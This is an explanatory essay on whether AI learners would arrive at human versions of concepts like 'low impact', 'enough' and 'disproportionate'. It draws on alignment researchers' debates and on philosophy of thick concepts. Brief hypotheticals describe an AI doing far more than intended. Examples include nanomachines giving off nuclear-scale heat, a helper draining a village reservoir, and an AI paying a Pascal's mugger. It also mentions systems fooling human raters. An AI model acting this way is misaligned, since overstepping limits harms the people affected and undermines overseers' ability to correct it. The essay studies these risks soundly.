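A baseline is appealing partly because nobody has to describe a good outcome from scratch. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that it can take a very large number of bits to identify even a safe one. But the baseline may need human judgement too. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy to compare an agent with one that always hands the decision to a person. That would help on the winding road, because a human driver wouldn't crash at the first bend, but it depends on the driver's judgement about what to do.

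### Two strawberries and nothing else

Kosoy has also argued directly that limited tasks are less simple than they sound, in the comments on Yudkowsky's post *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had written that humanity should start with AI for limited tasks, such as Yudkowsky's example of putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and doing nothing else. He thought humanity could wait to build AI that acts on extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more and thought longer.

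Kosoy suspected that getting an AI to do what a given agent wants might be easier than getting it to put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects. Kosoy argued that what the agent wants should have a fairly short mathematical description, whereas the strawberry task is "not a natural concept", because "undesirable side effects" hides a lot of complexity. Yudkowsky replied that people's preferences are very hard to extract, especially about situations unlike any in the training data and from human raters whom a clever system could fool. He thought it would be much easier to train an AI to accept correction.

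Bensinger conceded that limited tasks might be harder than extrapolated volition. But he argued that the first people to build such powerful AI might have only months or a few years before someone else destroyed the world with it, and he thought a limited task was a gamble that could succeed in that time. He also thought that a slightly wrong version of extrapolated volition could lead to far worse suffering than a slightly wrong strawberry machine. This defence was practical and did not depend on the concept being natural, so he and Kosoy were partly answering different questions.

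Wentworth also doubted that anyone could define limited impact without a lot of information about values, including which changes people care about. Bensinger suggested that an AI might need less of this information if it thought only about a particular five cubic feet of space. Wentworth answered that an AI building tiny machines in a one-metre cube while ignoring everything outside could give off as much heat as nuclear weapons. Bensinger agreed that relying on this limit would be frightening with an extremely intelligent system, but thought it could work with a weaker one that people sealed off and watched closely.

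A limit in cubic feet involves no human values, and any capable learner could grasp it, but it isn't what people mean by a modest footprint. For example, a rule to stay inside the fence would allow a garden helper to dig up the owner's rose but forbid it from knocking on a neighbour's door to report a burst pipe.

### No simple core, or none found yet?

A run of failed definitions is weak evidence that no definition exists. Mathematicians used calculus for well over a century before they had a satisfactory definition of a limit, and far fewer people have worked on impact measures. A concept can also be natural without a formula, as the concept of a dog is. *Low impact* allows that an AI might learn from training to make low-impact plans even if nobody can define them.

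Researchers also repaired several of the failures without mentioning values, as when the step-by-step comparison saved the vase. Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are versions of one formula:

impact = Σ wₓ × f(Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(current state))

Here x is a state or goal, Vₓ is how attainable it is, f determines whether gains count as well as losses, and wₓ is how much x matters. Two methods fit the same formula, which is encouraging, but the two groups built on each other's work, so they did not arrive at it independently.

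The weights are a harder problem. Each method leaves them open, whether in its list of variables, its description of states or its set of goals, and a more ingenious method won't remove the need to choose them. Suppose two owners have identical yards, but one would rather lose the vase than have glue on the gravel, and the other has the opposite preference. A formula that ignores preferences has to rank the two accidents the same way in both yards, so it will be wrong in one of them. A modest footprint therefore can't be completely defined without human values, which are needed to determine the ordering as well as the setting.

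That argument doesn't apply where every owner would agree. Nobody who asks for a pink car wants paint that kills bystanders, and nearly anyone with plans needs to stay alive and keep some resources. A simple core could still exist for disruptions on that scale, and the repairs so far are a modest reason to keep looking for it.

*Low impact* suggests that an AI could use a measure that covers only big effects to list the largest consequences of its plan, then ask a person about them before it starts. In the garden, the list might begin with draining the reservoir and flooding the path. The rose would be much further down, among the other plants the helper intends to move, and the owner would have to read that far to save it.

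## Would a better model of the world, people included, arrive at the human version?

A helper can't tell from soil and roots that one rose matters more than the others, but it could notice that the owner always waters that bush first, or hear her talk about her mother. The owner is part of the world too, and what she cares about affects what happens in the garden. So a learner that keeps getting better at predicting the garden should come to know what the lettuces need and also what limits she sets.

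The best argument that learners will converge on the human version of these concepts is that human limits shape events, so a good predictor has to represent them whether or not it has similar limits. For example, knowing what judges consider proportionate helps predict who will be in prison next year. The learner must keep its own forecasts separate from its forecasts of people, since the language models that predict text best already match human reading times less well than weaker models do.

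### Limits as facts about people

The commenter who found convergence more plausible for "trees" than for "justice" argued that people's ideas of justice depend partly on instincts that evolved over a long and chaotic history, and that a slightly different history could have produced different ones. The commenter allowed that some ideas connected with justice may come from the logic of cooperation, which any social learner would face.

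A learner can study what gave rise to a concept, such as plants, soil and the need to cooperate, or it can study what people say and do once they have the concept. It can't learn from plants and soil that a street's convention is ten litres, so the argument from prediction works for conventions only because the learner can also observe people.

It also works better for limits that many people share. Wentworth agreed that influential agents can make a concept natural, and added that the same thing happens without agents. If only one tree were left on Earth, much of its DNA sequence would predict nothing anywhere else, whereas the sequence shared by a forest of related trees is useful to anyone who studies them. One gardener's private limit is like the last tree's DNA. If that gardener becomes a landlord who decides how five hundred tenants water their gardens, the limit becomes worth learning,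 even though it is no better for the lettuces.

Limited memory also matters. The same commenter compared concepts to compressed files. The best way to compress a file without losing anything doesn't depend on how the file will be used, but if some details must be dropped, the best method depends on which ones the user can do without. A water company and a garden helper could both be excellent predictors of the same street, yet the company would keep the district's average and drop the owner's habits, while the helper would do the reverse.

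### What Wentworth expects

Wentworth distinguishes the things people care about, such as trees, windows and neighbours, from human values, which include how much people care about each thing and what they would give up for it. In late 2021 he raised his estimate of the chance that the hypothesis holds and covers the things people care about from roughly 70% to at least 85%. He was less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, and wrote that the main kind of argument against this was that values can differ widely between distant cultures. The 85% is one researcher's estimate about his own theory, so it is weak evidence.

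He repeated the first half of this view in May 2022 on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. In the episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he says people care about things like trousers and windows, not fluctuations in quantum fields, so a learner with the right abstractions has far fewer possible values to consider. But he also says people are bad at knowing what they like. For example, someone who names kale salad as their favourite food may be trying to make a good impression. In 2024 he and Lorell went further and argued that people have to learn their own values, treating feelings of reward as evidence. If so, the owner could be wrong about her own "enough", and a good observer might correct her.

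Wentworth also suggests that if a word has no natural abstraction behind it, people who use it will keep getting confused when they talk to one another, because no two of them mean quite the same thing. "Enough" seems to pass this test, as people rarely ask what it means. But the test could miss a problem, since Marti and colleagues found that people often wrongly believe that others share their version of a concept. Two neighbours can agree to give the garden beds "enough" water and learn only from the water bill that they meant different amounts.

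### Who draws the border of "poison"?

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that values can determine a category's border even when a simple test seems to settle it. One could test whether a substance is a fatal poison by seeing whether a person who takes it dies. Suppose one substance destroys a kidney, and another destroys most of the brain but leaves a body that a hospital can keep breathing. Most people would call only the second fatal, because they care far more about a brain than about a kidney. If the brain damage is severe but not complete, no experiment can show whether the person has died until people agree on which facts matter.

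Gardening has boundaries like this too. A lettuce that has bolted, or gone to seed, tastes bitter. A cook would say the heat had ruined it, while a seed collector would say it was just becoming useful. They could agree on every measurement of the plant and still disagree about whether the helper had looked after it properly.

Yudkowsky also explained why an uncertain border causes more trouble in a goal than in a description. People don't much mind exactly what counts as a paperclip, because anything that holds papers together will do. But a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible might fill the world with molecule-sized clips, which the people who trained it had never thought to rule out. Similarly, a rough idea of "enough" works well in a gardener's diary, but less well in a machine that pours until it reaches the border of what counts as enough.

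Some readers took arguments like this to mean that people may draw categories however they like. The blogger Zack Davis replied in 2021 that values choose which features we attend to, but the data then determine which categories work best. Davis illustrates this with a number that is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 8. We can treat it as the number of cans of water that a gardener used. The best guess is 4.5, and the average squared error of that guess is 5.25. Being told that the number is odd and being told that it is 4 or less both rule out half the possibilities, but they are not equally helpful. The first three rows below are Davis's, and the last two apply the same calculation to a line in a different place:

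| What a helper learns about the number of cans | Average squared error that remains |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.25 |
| Whether it is odd or even | 5.00 |
| Whether it is 1–4 or 5–8 | 1.25 |
| Whether it is 1–3 or 4–8 | 1.50 |
| Whether it is 1–2 or 3–8 | 2.25 |

Any learner that estimates amounts has a strong reason to divide them into less and more, and almost none to divide them into odd and even. It has only a weak reason to put the line between less and more at four rather than three. If all that matters is whether the path floods, which happens after the sixth can, the best line is at six. Davis's argument is therefore good support for a shared ordering, but where the line goes still depends on what the learner is trying to predict.

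Davis agrees with Yudkowsky about poison. Theobromine, a substance in chocolate, is harmless to people in normal amounts but can kill a dog. The list of human poisons would look arbitrary to a chemist who had never seen a human, but it is a coherent category for someone who wants to predict human health. The value judgment is people's decision that human health is worth predicting, and a learner can find out that they have made it.

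### Could an outsider learn the word?

Philosophers call "cruel" and "courageous" thick concepts because these words both describe an action and judge it. "Excessive" looks like another. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether an outsider could learn such a word without understanding why people use it. *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg, 2007) reconstructs the best-known argument about thick concepts, which John McDowell published in 1981.

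McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes and don't describe facts. Many non-cognitivists divided a thick concept into a neutral description and an attitude towards whatever fits it. If this division always worked, an outsider could learn the description, ignore the attitude and still predict how a community would apply the concept to new cases. McDowell doubted that an outsider could always do this. He thought the outsider has to try to make sense of the community's admiration or disapproval, but doesn't have to share it.

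If he is right, the actions that a word covers may have nothing in common that anyone could state in neutral terms. Tsu (2012) calls this the shapeless thesis in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against it in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They pointed out that people learn a moral word from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. If the examples had nothing in common, they argued, learners would have nothing to carry over to the next case, so there must be a pattern.

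Jackson, Pettit and Smith also point out that moral judgements closely follow the facts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and we change our minds. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we think it was wrong again.

Suppose an outsider has records of two hundred waterings in a village, each listing the plant, the weather, the number of litres and whether the villagers called the watering overdone. The outsider concludes that more than three litres for one plant is overdone. But nobody objects when a woman carries twenty litres up a hill for her late mother's rose, when a man does the same for the flowers on a grave, or when a couple do it for a tree their late son planted. In terms of plants and litres, these exceptions have little in common. Anyone who understands that people look after things in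 memory of the dead will see them as a single exception and can predict the next case.

So there is a pattern, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith require, but it depends on what the villagers care about, as McDowell would expect. This favors convergence because, unlike McDowell's outsider, a learner that models people can try to learn what the villagers see in the rose.

However, the argument from finite examples shows only that human learners can pick up the pattern, and human learners share a great deal besides the examples. The philosopher Simon Blackburn, a non-cognitivist, thinks there may be no neutral feature that unites everything people find funny. A person can still recognise a new joke as funny by noticing that they are laughing. People may judge that someone has gone too far in a similar way, by noticing their own embarrassment. A learner without these reactions has to model them, and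 it might do so wrongly from the same two hundred examples.

A learner may need many more examples to arrive at the human version, but it doesn't need a short definition. Blomberg mentions Jonathan Dancy's suggestion that artificial neural networks show how a purely physical system could learn a shapeless concept. Today's language models make this more plausible. The verdicts of Caldwell and colleagues' AI judge on scope mostly differed from people's only where people disagreed with one another. But such models aren't outsiders, because their training text is full of people explaining why something was too much.

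Blomberg considers McDowell's argument remarkably weak as an attack on non-cognitivism because it rests on a disputed intuition about what the outsider could do. He also complains that nobody has clearly explained how grasping the point of a concept in imagination differs from accepting the evaluation that comes with it. Without that explanation, it is hard to tell whether an AI model that predicts the villagers' verdicts has made sense of their grief. For the question of convergence, it matters more whether the predictions hold up in new cases.

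### Filling in what nobody said

A learner can't see every case, so it has to infer the rest. Queloz argues in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that this is harder for values than for most facts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that language models can overcome gaps and errors in their training text because true statements form a connected web that lies don't fit into. Queloz accepts this for subjects such as geography, where a learner that has read only that Paris is west of Prague can work out that Prague is east of Paris.

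In an example that Queloz takes from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, a single x lies somewhere in a three-by-three grid. Suppose we know that it isn't in the top row, the bottom row, or the right-hand square of the middle row. We can then infer that it isn't in the right-hand column. When facts overlap like this, a learner can recover a missing one or notice a false one.

Values may not overlap in this way. Queloz draws on value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and have no common unit of measure. When two statements about geography conflict, at least one is false, but honesty can favour telling a friend the truth while kindness favours silence, without either consideration being mistaken. Whoever acts on one may reasonably regret going against the other. A learner therefore can't treat the conflict as a sign of error, or work out how much kindness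 matters from how much honesty does.

In the garden, the helper can face gaps of both kinds. If Tuesday's rainfall is missing from the records, the helper can estimate it from the damp soil, the level of the water butt and the neighbour's rain gauge. If nobody has mentioned whether the owner minds troubling the neighbour, the soil won't help, but the owner's other habits may. Someone who always asks before borrowing a ladder will probably want the helper to ask about the hose. Queloz claims only that truths about values are partly unsystematic, so the argument suggests that a learner will need more examples of people's limits than of rainfall, not that those limits are impossible to learn.

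A helper can also predict how a particular person will resolve a conflict between values without resolving it itself. Queloz allows that a sophisticated model could become reliable at predicting which considerations people would find relevant. Existing systems fall short of this. Kaleido, which Taylor Sorensen and colleagues built from 218,000 values, rights and duties in 31,000 situations, lists the considerations that bear on a case and scores their relevance. But the scores roughly reflect how likely another language model, GPT-4, was to mention each consideration, which isn't the same as how much it matters to anyone.

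Queloz thinks even a perfect list would leave the owner with a decision, because only she can conclude what matters most to her here. This limits prediction if she hasn't made up her mind. If she has never considered whether she would rather lose the rose or wake the neighbour, a helper might correctly estimate a 60% chance that she would choose to wake him, but she may not yet have a preference for it to discover.

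### Whose version?

Suppose half the gardeners on a street stop watering at 10 litres and the other half at 20. A learner that must give one figure for everyone and wants to minimise its squared error should answer 15, which nobody pours. Its average squared error is 25. If it can find out which half each gardener belongs to, the error falls to zero. Better prediction therefore means learning individual limits instead of the average, provided the learner has enough information to tell people apart.

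A very good predictor would model the owner's limit, the street's custom and the national average, because each is needed to answer a different question. John Maxwell, commenting on Wentworth's work, distinguished the idea that there is one definitive abstraction from the idea that there are few enough for an AI's collection to include ours. The second is much easier to believe about limits, but it leaves Steiner's problem of choosing among several natural versions. Accuracy can't settle that choice, since all of them could be accurate.

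Queloz suggests training a model on the judgements of the people who will use it. That would work for the lettuces, which affect only their owner, but less well for the hose, because the neighbour has a say in that and isn't the one giving instructions.

People might also want a helper to follow the limit they would choose if they knew more and thought about it for longer. If half of the owner's 20 litres runs off the bed into the drain, for example, she would probably choose a lower limit if she knew. It is harder to predict whether she would stop carrying water to the rose after thinking about it for a month. The answer might depend on whom she talked to during that month.

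People can also have a clear idea of something that can't exist. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of combining ranked votes satisfies a short list of conditions that all sound reasonable, though most people could imagine such a system without noticing a problem. Wentworth has accepted that a natural abstraction could also describe something impossible. Any learner could understand the phrase "the limit we would all agree on after thinking it through", but there may be no such limit.

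### When an old concept has two heirs

New circumstances can split a concept that used to be single. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong calls the work of carrying a concept into such circumstances concept extrapolation, and discussed it in September 2022 in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. His example is heat. People once had one idea of how hot something was. Physicists now define temperature as the rate at which a system's energy changes with its entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder:

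T = dE/dS

Psychologists and brain scientists study the feeling of heat as a separate subject. On a cold morning, a metal railing and a wooden bench in the same garden have the same temperature, but the railing feels colder because it draws heat from the hand faster. Physical temperature and felt heat are both legitimate successors to the old concept, and nothing in that concept determines which one people had meant.

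"Disproportionate" may soon split into two meanings in the same way. Someone who asks a friend to check a hotel's reviews expects the friend to read perhaps ten. An AI agent could read ten thousand in a few minutes. That is disproportionate if the word means too much activity for such a small question, but not if it means too much trouble for whoever does the work. When people did all the work, too much activity was nearly always too much trouble as well, so even a complete record of past human judgements might not show which meaning to extend.

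Armstrong and his colleagues at the company Aligned AI built a simple test of this problem. An AI learned from pictures in which every smiling face carried the word "happy" and every other face carried the word "sad", so it could sort them perfectly using either the faces or the words. When it later saw unsmiling faces with the word "happy" on them, it was supposed to notice that the two features no longer matched and produce both interpretations. Armstrong stresses that a learner can't prepare in advance for every way features might stop occurring together, because any picture has hundreds of them. New examples show which ones do.

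Armstrong doesn't think human values have a true essence that the right method would find. He cites equality before the law as an extension of human values that turned out well. One can trace a fairly straight line from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, although the men who wrote it intended nothing of the sort. But he thinks that if people started again from the same instincts about fairness, they might arrive at a different idea of equality. This counts against convergence on a single human version, at least for the more complicated concepts, and suggests that several versions would be acceptable.

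If so, a cautious learner might try to satisfy several heirs at once. One method Armstrong mentions is to add up the logarithms of how well each interpretation does, which makes it very costly to neglect any of them. Suppose the owner's tank holds 60 litres, and "look after the garden" could mean watering the beds or keeping a reserve for a drought. Using 30 litres and keeping 30 gives

ln 30 + ln 30 ≈ 6.8

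while using 59 and keeping 1 gives

ln 59 + ln 1 ≈ 4.1

The helper would therefore divide the water. Armstrong describes this way of combining interpretations as a placeholder, and it fails when two interpretations require opposite actions. It also works better for quantities, such as litres of water, than for permissions such as borrowing a hose, which can't be divided.

### Does predicting people solve the problem or move it?

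In the comments on Arbital's article about the settings that greater intelligence doesn't correct, two readers debated whether a model of people would be enough. The more hopeful one thought designers could get such settings right either by working them out and building them in, or by building a system that defers to what people judge, or would judge if they thought about it. This commenter found deferring much more promising, partly because designers will need the same techniques anyway to make an AI defer to human values.

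The sceptic replied that saying an AI will "just predict that by modeling humans" may only hide the unsolved problems. In his example, a designer has never heard of Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger asks for a small sum and promises an enormous reward. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is large enough, paying still looks worthwhile when the reward is multiplied by its tiny probability. An AI trained to predict what people approve of might learn that "choose whatever has the best expected result" fits nearly every judgement in its training data. It would seem sensible throughout training, then give everything to the first stranger who promised a large enough reward.

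The same could happen with limits. Suppose a helper learns from thousands of ordinary gardens a simple rule that is nearly always right: people approve of whatever saves the most plants for the least trouble. One dry summer, the helper could save every plant in the village by opening a single valve, which would drain the reservoir. The rule wrongly predicts that people would approve. A better predictor would not make this mistake, but the helper may have no examples where the two predictions differ.

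The hopeful commenter was as optimistic about the idea for the machine-learning systems of the time as for a future superintelligence that could predict people almost perfectly. The sceptic thought this confidence assumed a separate safeguard, a system that would accept correction and catch a bad prediction before it did harm.

The hopeful view that a better model would contain the human limit seems right for familiar cases, because people have judged many of them and a learner that gets them wrong can find out. In unfamiliar cases, the learner has to predict judgements that nobody has made, and a simple rule that fits all the old ones may be wrong. More capable learners should find better rules, since they can draw on everything people have written about reservoirs, droughts and neighbours, but they will also be able to do more things that nobody has judged.
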